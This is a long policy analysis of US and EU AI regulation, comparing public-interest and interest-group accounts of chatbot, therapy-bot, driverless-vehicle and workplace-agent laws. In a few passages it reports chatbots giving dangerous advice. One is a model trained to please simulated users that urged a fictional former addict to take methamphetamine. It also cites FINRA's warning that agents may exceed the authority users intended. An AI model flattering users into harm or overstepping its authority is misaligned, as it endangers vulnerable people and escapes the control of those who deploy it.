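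Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* recommends a federal law that would ban gamified rewards and require both disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient and protocols for conversations about self-harm. Many of the state laws contain versions of all three. Google may have shaped these laws, or it may have endorsed measures that legislators were going to adopt anyway.

Consumer groups had a model bill too. EPIC, a privacy group, wrote the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. It would treat chatbots as products and make their makers liable for defects, much as car makers are. More than 70 organisations endorsed it, and legislators in Arizona and Vermont introduced versions. In October, twelve states had companion chatbot laws, but Arizona and Vermont did not. The bill that reached Arizona's governor was the one Google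 supported. This contrast fits the interest group account, although stricter bills are usually harder to pass even without organised opposition.

### Critics, private lawsuits and privacy

Some of the strongest opposition to Colorado's bill came from the people it was supposed to help. Juliana's mother, Cynthia Montoya, had approached Colorado legislators seeking a law to make chatbots safer for minors, but she later testified against the bill they produced. An advocate who testified beside her and writes as slowtechrevolution calls the bill "worse than doing nothing" in *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead* and says its sponsors never included parents like Montoya in the drafting.

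The advocate objected mainly that terms such as "reasonable measures" and "technically feasible" would let companies set their own standard. A lobbyist told senators that the industry would develop a standard, but none existed yet. Colorado's attorney general has since answered part of this objection with rules, proposed in August, that list the factors the state would consider, such as whether safeguards work and how well a company tests its product. Companies would keep some discretion, but the state would judge how they used it.

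A second objection is that passing a weak law delays a strong one. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which campaigned for an alternative in Hawaii, fears legislators will think they have solved the problem. California and New York both passed stricter laws within about a year of their first ones, which counts against that fear. But both states had unusually active legislatures, and the advocate in Colorado reports that legislators there often refuse to revisit a subject for several years.

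By contrast, Healthier Colorado's *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026) praises the law as the strongest of its kind in the country and notes that students and community groups had campaigned for it.

Private lawsuits were another point of conflict. If only the attorney general can enforce a law, its effect depends on the office's staff and budget. The final fiscal note for Colorado's law, *Conversational AI Service Operator Requirements* (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, 2026), projects only a minimal increase in the state's workload. Officials may expect companies to comply, or they may expect to do little enforcement.

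| State | Who can sue under the chatbot law |
|---|---|
| California, Oregon, Washington | The state and, in some cases, injured people |
| Most other states with companion chatbot laws | The state only |

KQ2's *States are rushing to regulate AI chatbots* (2026), an article produced by Wysa, which makes a mental health chatbot, lists New Hampshire as another state that allows private suits. Under California's SB 243, an injured user can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The fees make it worthwhile for a lawyer to take a case with small damages.

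Families can still sue under general law where the chatbot law gives them no right to sue. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the claims they have used, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive marketing. The Colorado advocate expects courts to throw out such suits once companies can show they obeyed a statute. That seems too pessimistic because, unless the law says otherwise, courts usually treat compliance with a safety law as evidence of care but not as a complete defence. Compliance could still weaken a family's case.

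Many duties apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, and critics think companies can avoid them by not finding out. Arizona's strictest rules would have covered only minors with an account, leaving out a child who uses a free chatbot without signing in. The industry's best argument for lighter rules is privacy. Bagchi argues that a company cannot verify a user's age without invading privacy, and that Hawaii's looser standard of "reasonable certainty" might force companies to collect more data on everyone.

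Both sides have a point, because a law that protects children from a chatbot needs some way to tell who is a child. States have handled this differently. Colorado and Georgia require commercially reasonable methods of estimating age, though Georgia requires them only in proportion to the risk of sexual content. New York requires several methods, at least one of which must not depend on government identification, and companies must delete the age data afterwards. Deletion reduces the harm from a later data breach, but adults still have to prove their age. The privacy argument can justify limiting the duty to check ages, but not exempting a chatbot because it is part of another service.

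### How common is the harm?

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how dangerous chatbots are. In March 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum counted 13, mostly filed by parents of children who had harmed themselves or tried to. In September, NPR found at least 75, but its count included suits over any alleged harm from chatbots, so comparing the two counts does not show how fast cases grew. Lawyers may also have filed more suits after the January settlements even if chatbots had become no more dangerous.

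Estimating the risk requires the number of users as well as the number of victims. The California committee reports that about half of teenagers have used companion chatbots, 24 percent at least weekly and 11 percent daily. If 5 million American teenagers use them every week and have a suicide rate of 6 per 100,000 a year, close to the national rate for their age, about 300 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the risk by 10 percent, there would be 30 more deaths, and nobody could identify them by counting cases in which a teenager had talked to a chatbot.

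That calculation also shows that even a small effect could be serious, since thirty deaths a year would justify a crisis protocol that costs each company little. But chatbots might also prevent some suicides by comforting lonely users or referring them to help, so the net effect could be smaller than the individual cases suggest. The chat logs in some lawsuits are strong evidence that particular conversations were dangerous, but they don't show how often such conversations occur.

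Company data come closer to providing a rate. OpenAI's figures suggest that about 560,000 ChatGPT users a week may show signs of a psychosis- or mania-related emergency, according to the California committee. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published the data in 2025, so that is about 7 in 10,000. Some of these people would have been ill without a chatbot, and the figure doesn't separate them from people whose illness a chatbot caused or made worse. Mengesha and colleagues' estimates of conversations about suicide are similarly limited, because they don't show how many users came to harm.

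Adults are at risk too. The committee's list of alleged cases includes a 23-year-old in Texas who died after a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT, and NPR describes a lawsuit over the death of a 36-year-old Florida man who used Gemini. KQ2 cites a survey by KFF, a health research organisation, in which 28 percent of adults under 30 had asked AI about their mental health in the past year. Yet the strictest rules cover only minors. A public interest theorist can defend this limit on the grounds that adults are better able to judge a product, but an adult in a mental health crisis may judge it no better than a child.

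Some companies changed their products before most of the laws took effect. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18, Meta introduced parental controls, and OpenAI let parents link their accounts to their children's and receive alerts about acute distress. If harm falls in 2027, researchers will struggle to separate the effect of the laws from that of these changes. The data may improve from July 2027, when companies must start reporting each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports.

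### What the families won

Families with little money helped to win duties of conduct in twelve states against some of the richest companies in the world. The strongest version of the interest group claim, that power alone decides, does not explain this well. It explains California especially poorly, because Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters there, yet the state lets users sue and now requires independent audits. The rules in California and New York also became stricter as the industry grew, which is the opposite of what Callander's race predicts.

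The families did have allies. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, had existed for two decades before the first chatbot laws, and 42 attorneys general signed a letter to AI companies in December 2025. Bereaved parents also had sympathy, which Callander lists among the sources of a group's power. Group power could therefore explain the laws, but only if it includes sympathy as well as money and organisation. How much public attention explains the result without interest groups is a separate question.

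Industry was also divided. Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a California ballot measure in early 2026, then dropped it after other child-safety groups objected to both the measure and the process. Legislators based the second California law partly on that proposal, and OpenAI supported the bill. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended, and a group representing start-ups complained of disproportionate costs. OpenAI already offered parents some of the controls the law requires, so compliance may cost it less than it would cost a new rival. OpenAI also faced blame for a teenager's death and could sincerely have wanted the rules.

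The near-unanimous votes are weaker evidence of the families' strength than they appear. Nebraska passed its act 49 to 0 after Google supported a bill of the same name, so senators may have faced little opposition. California's Senate passed its second bill 39 to 0 while trade groups were still asking for changes, which is better evidence that legislators were willing to impose costs on the industry.

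The exemptions and the limits on private suits fit the two weaker versions of the claim, in which power adjusts rules that respond to risk or influences only their details. Which version fits better depends on how much of children's chatbot use takes place in exempt products. If the share is 5 percent, the exemption for embedded chatbots is a detail, but if it is 60 percent, the companies kept most of their market free of the new duties. The share could grow as companies build chatbots into search pages, email and phones, where laws that exempt embedded features may not apply.

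## Case evidence: AI that competes with licensed or unionised workers

Several states ban chatbots from offering therapy, but no state requires a licensed human to supervise the same kind of chatbot when it is used as a companion. Therapy may be the more dangerous use, because many people who seek it are seriously ill. But therapists also had professional associations long before chatbots existed, so interest group power could explain the difference too. For AI that competes with such workers, the two explanations differ mainly over low-risk tasks, where only the interest group explanation predicts heavy rules.

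### The Illinois therapy law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on August 1, 2025. It reserves therapy for licensed professionals and defines therapy broadly, as services that diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. It also limits how licensed therapists may use AI.

| Task | Rule for a therapist who wants to use AI |
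|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing, messages about logistics | Allowed |
| Keeping notes, finding referrals | Allowed, with the client's written consent if AI records or transcribes the session |
| Drafting a treatment plan | Therapist must review and approve it |
| Therapeutic conversation, independent decisions, detecting emotions or mental states | Prohibited |

The rules mostly get stricter as the possible harm from a mistake grows, which fits the public interest account. The ban on detecting mental states fits less well because it makes no exception for supervised use. It apparently bars a therapist from using software that flags signs of suicidal thoughts in a transcript, even if the therapist checks every flag. The companion chatbot laws, by contrast, require companies to detect such thoughts.

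The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) enforces the Act and sets fines according to the harm done, up to $10,000 per violation. If it counted each user as a separate violation, it could fine a company with 1,000 users in Illinois up to $10 million.

The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, which has more than 5,000 active members, started the campaign for HB 1806. The chapter's *NASW-IL Initiative HB 1806 Passes IL Senate Unanimously* (2025) calls the bill the chapter's initiative and thanks members for calling and emailing legislators. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), the House passed the bill 105 to 0, the Senate passed an amended version 56 to 0, and the House accepted the changes 112 to 0, with one member voting present.

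IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) describes the Act as a collaboration between the department, legislators and the association. The announcement states the aim of protecting providers' jobs, but the Act's own statement of purpose mentions only the people who seek therapy. Whatever the aim, the profession helped write a rule that shields it from competition.

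Other states have followed. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. An app maker's page, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), counts six states with laws aimed at these products. It leaves out Colorado and Maine and adds Utah, whose 2025 law relies on disclosure and does not ban such chatbots, according to the law firm HeplerBroom.

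### Whom the Illinois law leaves out

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. These exemptions depend on who gives the help and what they call it, so they follow the boundary of the profession more closely than they follow risk. A priest or a volunteer in recovery from addiction may have much less training than a therapist but talk with people who are just as ill.

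However, the Act leaves clergy and peer supporters free to continue, even though they offer a cheap human alternative to therapy. A purely self-interested profession might not have exempted them. Constitutional protection of religion and the political strength of churches may partly explain the exemption.

It is less clear which chatbots fall outside the Act. A researcher's commentary, *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, concludes that spiritual support chatbots remain legal and that some therapy products could present themselves as self-help. The claim about spiritual chatbots is doubtful, because the Act defines religious counselling as the work of clergy and other religious leaders, and peer support as the work of people with lived experience. The claim about self-help is more plausible. A general assistant that never mentions therapy may comfort a depressed user for hours, and the state would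 have to decide whether that counts as a therapy service. The label may affect the risk, since someone who believes they are already in therapy may stop looking for a therapist, but changing the label does not make the same replies safe.

Physicians also received special treatment. The bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in January 2025 listed them among the licensed professionals whose use of AI it would restrict, but a House committee removed them in March. The final text probably lets psychiatrists use AI in ways that psychologists may not, since a literal reading would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which legislators can hardly have intended. Psychiatric nurses, who also treat severely ill patients, remain on the list, so patient risk does not explain the change. The association later thanked the state's medical society for its "crucial support".

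A similar California bill, SB 903, covered psychiatrists in its April version, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026). The California Medical Association opposed the bill unless amended, and asked for tighter language about which clinicians it covered. So doctors' associations supported the bill that left doctors out and resisted the one that included them. The California bill was also broader in other ways, which could explain some of the resistance.

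### Are therapy chatbots dangerous?

In *NASW-IL Advocacy At Work* (2025), the social workers' association NASW-Illinois argues on safety grounds that therapy depends on empathy, ethical judgement, trust, clinical experience and accountability, which no algorithm can provide. It cites a chatbot that approved of taking methamphetamine before driving a cab and one that told a user to commit suicide. The association attributes these replies to unregulated products filling gaps in care while investors put billions of dollars into them. It worries most about children, people in crisis and the privacy of what they disclose.

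The association also rejects the argument that chatbots can make up for a shortage of therapists, calling it a "dangerous myth" because it sees the shortage as a public health problem that technology cannot solve. But it accepts AI as a tool for licensed professionals. It also wanted to stop unlicensed people from offering therapy under unprotected titles such as "coach", a loophole unrelated to AI.

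Accountability is the strongest of these points. A therapist can lose their licence for giving dangerous advice, but a chatbot has no licence to revoke, though its maker can still be sued.

The methamphetamine example is weaker than it sounds, because no patient received the advice. The department's announcement describes what seems to be the same case, in which a chatbot recommended the drug to a fictional former addict. It appears to come from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to please simulated users, and the model then told an invented taxi driver what he wanted to hear. The experiment still matters because companies also train chatbots on users' approval.

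Stanford researchers found failures in publicly available chatbots. In one test, they posed as a user who had just lost a job and asked about tall bridges in New York. A therapy chatbot gave a bridge's height without recognising a possible suicide risk. Because the researchers wrote the messages, the tests show that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

Trials have found that chatbots can reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had built for mental health treatment. They assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to four weeks with the chatbot or to a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among Therabot users with depression and 31 percent among those with anxiety, significantly more than on the waiting list. Users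 rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients in other studies rate theirs with a human therapist, which counts against the claim that only a human can earn a patient's trust. An earlier trial found that another chatbot, Woebot, reduced depression, but that trial covered only 70 students over two weeks.

However, staff supervised Therabot during the trial. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct the chatbot's inappropriate replies, or about once for every four of its 106 users. The trial is therefore better evidence for a supervised chatbot than for one that a teenager downloads and uses alone. It also doesn't show whether Therabot works as well as a human therapist, because the comparison group had no treatment.

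For people who cannot find a therapist, chatbots should be compared with no treatment. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*. In its argument about the shortage, the association assumes that banning chatbots will lead people to better care, but it offers no evidence for this.

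The evidence supports strict conditions on therapy chatbots better than it supports a complete ban. Illinois bars AI from therapeutic conversation even when a licensed professional supervises it, so a clinic there could not offer Therabot as the researchers ran it. The Act sets no standard that a chatbot could meet to become legal. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would exempt AI therapy within qualified research programmes. Without such an exemption, the ban would prevent local trials that could show whether the ban is justified.

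### Clinical judgement in California

On September 30, 2026, Governor Newsom signed or vetoed four California bills that would have kept humans in charge of particular decisions.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 903 | Therapists' associations, a health workers' union | Therapy only from licensed professionals, with limits on AI in treatment and screening | Vetoed |
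| AB 1979 | California Nurses Association | Reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement | Signed |
| AB 2575 | California Nurses Association, state labour federation | Protection for clinicians who override AI | Vetoed |
| SB 947 | State labour federation | No firing or discipline based solely on automated systems | Signed |

SB 903 had passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Its opponents included hospitals, the California Chamber of Commerce and Teladoc, a remote medical care company. The Chamber and TechNet, a technology trade group, warned that the bill would effectively ban tools such as guided journaling between sessions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected to how broad the restrictions were, including a requirement that professionals approve routine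 screening decisions. Opponents had made a similar complaint, but he may have reached his view independently. Either way, the profession's preferred rule covered low-risk tasks, as the interest group account predicts, and its breadth helped to defeat it.

The nurses' first version of AB 1979 was also very strict. The March draft banned AI from any activity requiring a licensed professional's judgement (California Assembly Committee on Health, *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, 2026). In May the hospitals' lobbyist urged legislators to vote against the bill (Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*). By July the bill mainly required employers to take reasonable steps to let clinicians use their own judgement (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026). The hospitals then became neutral (California Hospital Association, *Bill Tracker*, 2026), and Newsom signed the bill. The final law still bars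 AI from independently performing work reserved for licence holders. The interest group account predicts this kind of compromise when both sides have organised.

AB 2575 would have protected health workers from retaliation for overriding AI. Newsom objected that it would make the Labor Commissioner rule on clinical standards outside that office's expertise. Unions did better with SB 947, which the California Chamber of Commerce opposed for its broad definitions, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Under that law, employers may still use the software as long as it does not make the decision alone.

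### Insurance claims, legal advice and protected titles

Some human-only rules restrict how insurers use AI. Rinehart's *Human-by-Law* (2026) counts seven states that passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in decisions about insurance coverage or payment. Utah's SB 319, for example, requires health professionals to base these decisions on their own medical judgement, not an AI recommendation, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*.

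The California Medical Association sponsored a similar law in 2024. Doctors have a financial stake in such laws because a denied claim can leave them unpaid. Patients also want fewer wrong denials, so the two groups' interests against insurers are much the same. The association supported limits on insurers' AI but resisted SB 903's limits on doctors' own AI. Both positions fit its members' interests, but they also fit the principle that a doctor should make the final decision.

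Requiring human sign-off may have little effect. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna, using software that flagged claims, had rejected more than 300,000 of them in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Reviews that short would barely protect patients and would save few jobs.

The legal profession needed no new statute to keep AI out, because states already reserve legal practice for licensed lawyers. In 2023 the company DoNotPay dropped a plan for AI to coach a defendant through a traffic hearing after, according to its founder, state bar officials threatened prosecution. Traffic tickets are among the lowest-risk legal matters, so this fits the interest group prediction. But the Federal Trade Commission later penalised the company for claiming, without adequate testing, that its service could replace a lawyer, which suggests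 customers did need some protection.

Legislators sometimes overrule the legal profession on low-risk work. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that a program for preparing wills and other documents amounted to practising law without a licence. Within months the state legislature exempted such software as long as it clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer. Simple forms then needed only disclosure, as the public interest account predicts.

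Laws on protected titles are also lighter than a ban. California's AB 489, which the California Medical Association helped to sponsor in 2025, forbids AI companies from using terms that falsely imply a health care licence. Like certification, it restricts the title but not the service. The rule would reduce false trust whether or not it raised doctors' incomes. A title law would be enough if the only danger of a therapy chatbot were that people mistook it for a therapist. The dangerous replies in the Stanford tests would call for stronger rules, because users may follow a chatbot's advice even when they know it is not a therapist.

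### How safe are driverless vehicles?

Driverless vehicles have the best hazard data of the AI uses compared here, and most of it comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, found that Waymo vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Waymo claims that its vehicles had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026), a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply that Waymo vehicles had about 185 injury crashes, or 0.7 per million miles, where human drivers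 would have had about 1,026, or 3.8 per million miles.

Insurance claims also point to better safety. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo vehicles had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent compared with human-driven recent cars that had modern safety features, so Waymo's use of newer vehicles explains little of the difference.

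The dispute is mainly about the human benchmark. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, notes that data on human crashes are easy to obtain, while driverless data are much harder to sort. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) finds 1.67 incidents per million driverless miles, not far below the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for American drivers. But the driverless count includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report, and the incidents come from many places while the mileage comes only from California.

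The two human rates of 4.06 and 2.1 also differ because they cover different roads and kinds of crash. Using the lower, national rate in the insurers' study would shrink Waymo's advantage from 68 percent to about 39 percent. That would probably understate its safety, because robotaxis work mostly in cities, where crashes are more frequent. Waymo therefore seems safer than human drivers, but how much safer depends on the benchmark.

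The same study found that Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers was smaller in Austin, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Austin's school district had also recorded Waymo vehicles illegally passing stopped school buses, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. Crash rates do not count such violations unless they cause a crash.

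There is much less evidence on deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, or about three in 271 million miles, so even if Waymo had none over that distance, that would be only modest evidence that it prevents deaths. More importantly, the data cover robotaxis, while most of the bills that unions support concern heavy trucks, which take longer to stop and do more damage in a crash.

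### Union campaigns for a human operator

The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, have led the American campaign for human operators. They argue that a trained person can handle failures that software cannot, and they also want to protect drivers' jobs.

| Place | Rule or proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2023 and 2024 | Human operator in heavy driverless trucks | Passed and vetoed twice |
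| Kentucky, 2024 | Human driver in the heaviest driverless trucks until July 31, 2026 | Enacted within a law that allowed driverless vehicles |
| Colorado, 2025 | Licensed driver on board driverless commercial trucks | Passed and vetoed |
| New York, 2026 | Governor's plan to allow some robotaxis outside New York City, which unions opposed | Withdrawn |

In California and Colorado, Democratic governors vetoed bills requiring a human on board driverless trucks, which Democratic legislatures had passed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, argued among other things that state agencies already had the authority to set safety rules. Kentucky's law was a lopsided compromise, because the Teamsters had opposed the whole bill and got only a temporary limit. Texas, where driverless trucks already carry freight, now requires state authorisation for them but no human on board.

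New York and Texas fit the prediction that rules will be strictest where unions are strongest. About a fifth of New York's workers belong to a union, compared with fewer than a twentieth of Texas's, and New York's rules are stricter. California fits poorly because its unions are strong, yet driverless taxis carry passengers there every day.

Existing law helps explain the pattern. New York already required a driver to keep a hand on the wheel, so unions only had to stop a change. Colorado and California already allowed driverless vehicles in some form, so unions there had to win a new law and the governor's signature. The status quo also helped lawyers, whose existing monopoly covered AI without a new vote. Neither account gives much weight to this advantage.

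Unions can also get human-operator rules without legislation. In 2025 dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract that bars fully automated port equipment. Such agreements restrict automation for as long as the contract lasts, but they don't appear in counts of laws.

Freight train crews are the clearest example of a staffing rule with disputed safety evidence. US federal rules require two crew members on most freight trains, while Rinehart notes that European countries have moved to one. The Federal Railroad Administration withdrew an earlier version of the rule in 2019 after finding too little evidence that larger crews were safer, then adopted the current one in 2024 under an administration friendlier to unions. Train engineering had hardly changed in those five years, so politics is the more likely explanation for the reversal, although a 2023 derailment in Ohio had also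 increased public concern about rail safety.

Companies sometimes keep a human on board when the law doesn't require it. Aurora began running driverless trucks in Texas in May 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put an observer back in the seat at the request of PACCAR, which had built the trucks. PACCAR had no drivers' jobs to protect, so caution about a new technology can lead to the same demand that unions make.

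### How a profession can be self-interested and right

The Illinois law is the clearest success for an organised profession, and its supporters had both moral and financial motives, much like a "bootleggers and Baptists" coalition. But therapists have clinical experience that legislators lack, and they see patients whom bad advice has hurt. This knowledge makes them good witnesses, even though it also puts them in competition with AI.

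Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people use a therapy chatbot. A human therapist would help each of them by 10 points on some scale, the chatbot by 4, and no treatment by 0. After a ban, some users find a therapist and the rest get no treatment.

| Users who find a therapist after the ban | Therapists' new clients | Change in users' total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −400 |
| 20 | 20 | −200 |
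| 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 70 | 70 | +300 |

Therapists gain from the ban if even one user switches to them, but users as a group gain only if more than 40 switch. The interests of therapists and the public therefore align when therapists are easy to find and conflict when they are scarce. If the chatbot did harm on average, the ban would help users even if nobody switched, and the profession would be right to support it whatever its motives.

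Researchers could estimate the effects of Illinois's ban on therapy chatbots by following people who used them before the ban and comparing them with similar people in Utah, which chose disclosure. If the ban protects patients, suicide attempts and psychiatric emergencies among these users should fall relative to Utah. If it mostly protects therapists, fees and waiting times should rise while emergencies stay the same. If emergencies fall and fees rise, the question would be whether the safety gain was worth the higher fees. The comparison would be difficult because general chatbots remain available in both states, and many users may switch to them.

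A profession's response to better evidence can also indicate its motives. An association that cares mainly about safety should accept a chatbot that passes a demanding trial under supervision, while one that cares mainly about jobs would oppose it however well it performed. The Teamsters could pass the same test by supporting a rule that expires once driverless trucks have crashed less often than human drivers over a fixed number of miles. Campaigners who fail this test may still be right about today's products, but their support would be weak evidence for keeping the rule as the products improve.

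## Case evidence: workplace agents and automated trading

Most office workers have no group like the therapists' association or the Teamsters to press for limits on AI agents, and the law places few limits on agents that do office work. The interest group account also predicts fairly light rules for automated trading, because most of the investors at risk are scattered, but trading algorithms have faced strict rules for more than a decade.

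### Which rules reach a workplace agent

A workplace agent is an AI system that a company uses in its own business to complete multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert lists six types of agent that these firms have begun to explore. They talk to customers, write software, detect fraud, watch for market abuse, run business processes or place trades. He warns that agents may exceed the authority a user intended to give them, and that their long chains of reasoning can be hard to audit.

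Few laws mention such agents, and most companion chatbot laws exempt workplace tools. The law that applies depends mainly on the task.

| Task | General law that applies | Rules specific to AI or automation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing software or internal reports | Contract, negligence | None |
| Answering customers, deciding refunds | Contract, negligence, consumer protection | Disclosure in the EU and some states |
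| Handling personal data | Privacy and data breach law | Limits on fully automated decisions in the EU |
| Screening job applicants, evaluating staff | Employment and discrimination law | Notice and human review in Colorado from 2027, high-risk duties in the EU from December 2027 |
| Placing trades | Securities law | Pre-trade controls, testing, registration |

An employer is usually liable for its AI agent's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 because the chatbot on its website had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same reasoning should apply to an agent that wrongly refuses a refund, although few people will go to court over a small sum.

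Software makers may also be liable. Workday sells software that screens job applicants. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant pursue a discrimination claim against the company, on the theory that it had acted on the employers' behalf.

Standards written specifically for agents are mostly voluntary. Singapore's government published a framework for agents in January 2026, and FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms "may wish to consider" where a human should oversee an agent and how to track its actions. Ruppert adds that his observations create no new requirements.

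### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado tried to impose heavier duties on some of these uses. In May 2024 it became the first state to pass a sweeping law on how businesses use AI, covering systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing, insurance or health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it but called for revisions before it took effect (National Law Review, 2026).

Legislators moved the start date from February to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's xAI then challenged the law in federal court, which temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27 (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*), and Polis signed it on May 14.

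| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Run a risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Assess the system's impact | Yes | No |
| Tell people that the system is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Offer human review of such a decision | Yes, if technically feasible | Yes, on request |

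Existing discrimination law still applies, but the 2026 law adds no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action.

Businesses had asked for many of these changes. The law firm Lathrop GPM (2026) reports that they had criticised the 2024 law for its broad risk management duties and impact assessments, which the new law drops. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, credits the changes to a bipartisan committee that the state set up as worries about overregulation grew. The Trump administration shared those worries, and the governor seems to have shared them too.

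Bargaining has continued over the detailed rules that Colorado's attorney general must write. He had already revised his draft in response to comments in September, and promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve more months after the final rules appear and for an estimate of their cost. Banking and technology groups also pressed for changes, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

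This is one of the better AI cases for the interest group account. A few thousand companies would have paid for the 2024 law, and its benefits would have gone to job applicants and borrowers who mostly did not know it existed. The companies got rid of its most expensive duties before anyone had to comply with them. But legislators had a more immediate reason to act, since a court had just blocked the law. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 law in the Senate, also sponsored its replacement, perhaps because he preferred a narrower law to none.

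What the 2026 law removed matters more than how much it removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hiring tool rejects 60 of 100 older applicants and 40 of 100 equally qualified younger ones. Under the 2026 law, each of the 60 can ask for an explanation and a human review. Even accurate explanations would not reveal the gap, which appears only when someone compares the two groups. An impact assessment could make that comparison. The remaining duties are better suited to a mistake about one person, such as a wrong date of birth, than to discrimination, the harm that prompted the original law.

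### How the EU chooses high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties, short of prohibition, on uses it calls high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test for accuracy, keep records and allow for human oversight. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment. Systems can also qualify if their use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight fields, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and policing.

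A listed system that does not profile people is exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human decision. So the same agent is high-risk when it ranks job applicants but not when it writes software for the same company.

The EU AI Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, even though banks are a concentrated interest and borrowers are not. This counts against the strongest version of the interest group claim. The Act does exempt software that detects financial fraud. Banks wanted that exemption, but most of their customers would want it too.

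Automated trading isn't on the list. Trading algorithms don't make decisions about particular people, and the Act is mainly about health, safety and fundamental rights. Before the European Commission adds a use to the list, it must also consider whether EU law already limits the risk, and trading algorithms have had detailed EU rules since 2018. Existing law also helps explain why so few American AI documents mention finance.

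Risk explains the military exemption least well. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even though a targeting system can do more harm than a credit-scoring system. The official justification is that the EU treaties leave national security to member states. Governments wanted that limit and defence companies benefit from it, so the exemption is weak evidence about lobbying.

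The EU has since delayed the high-risk duties through a simplification package that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The package has been in force since July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Annex III list | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
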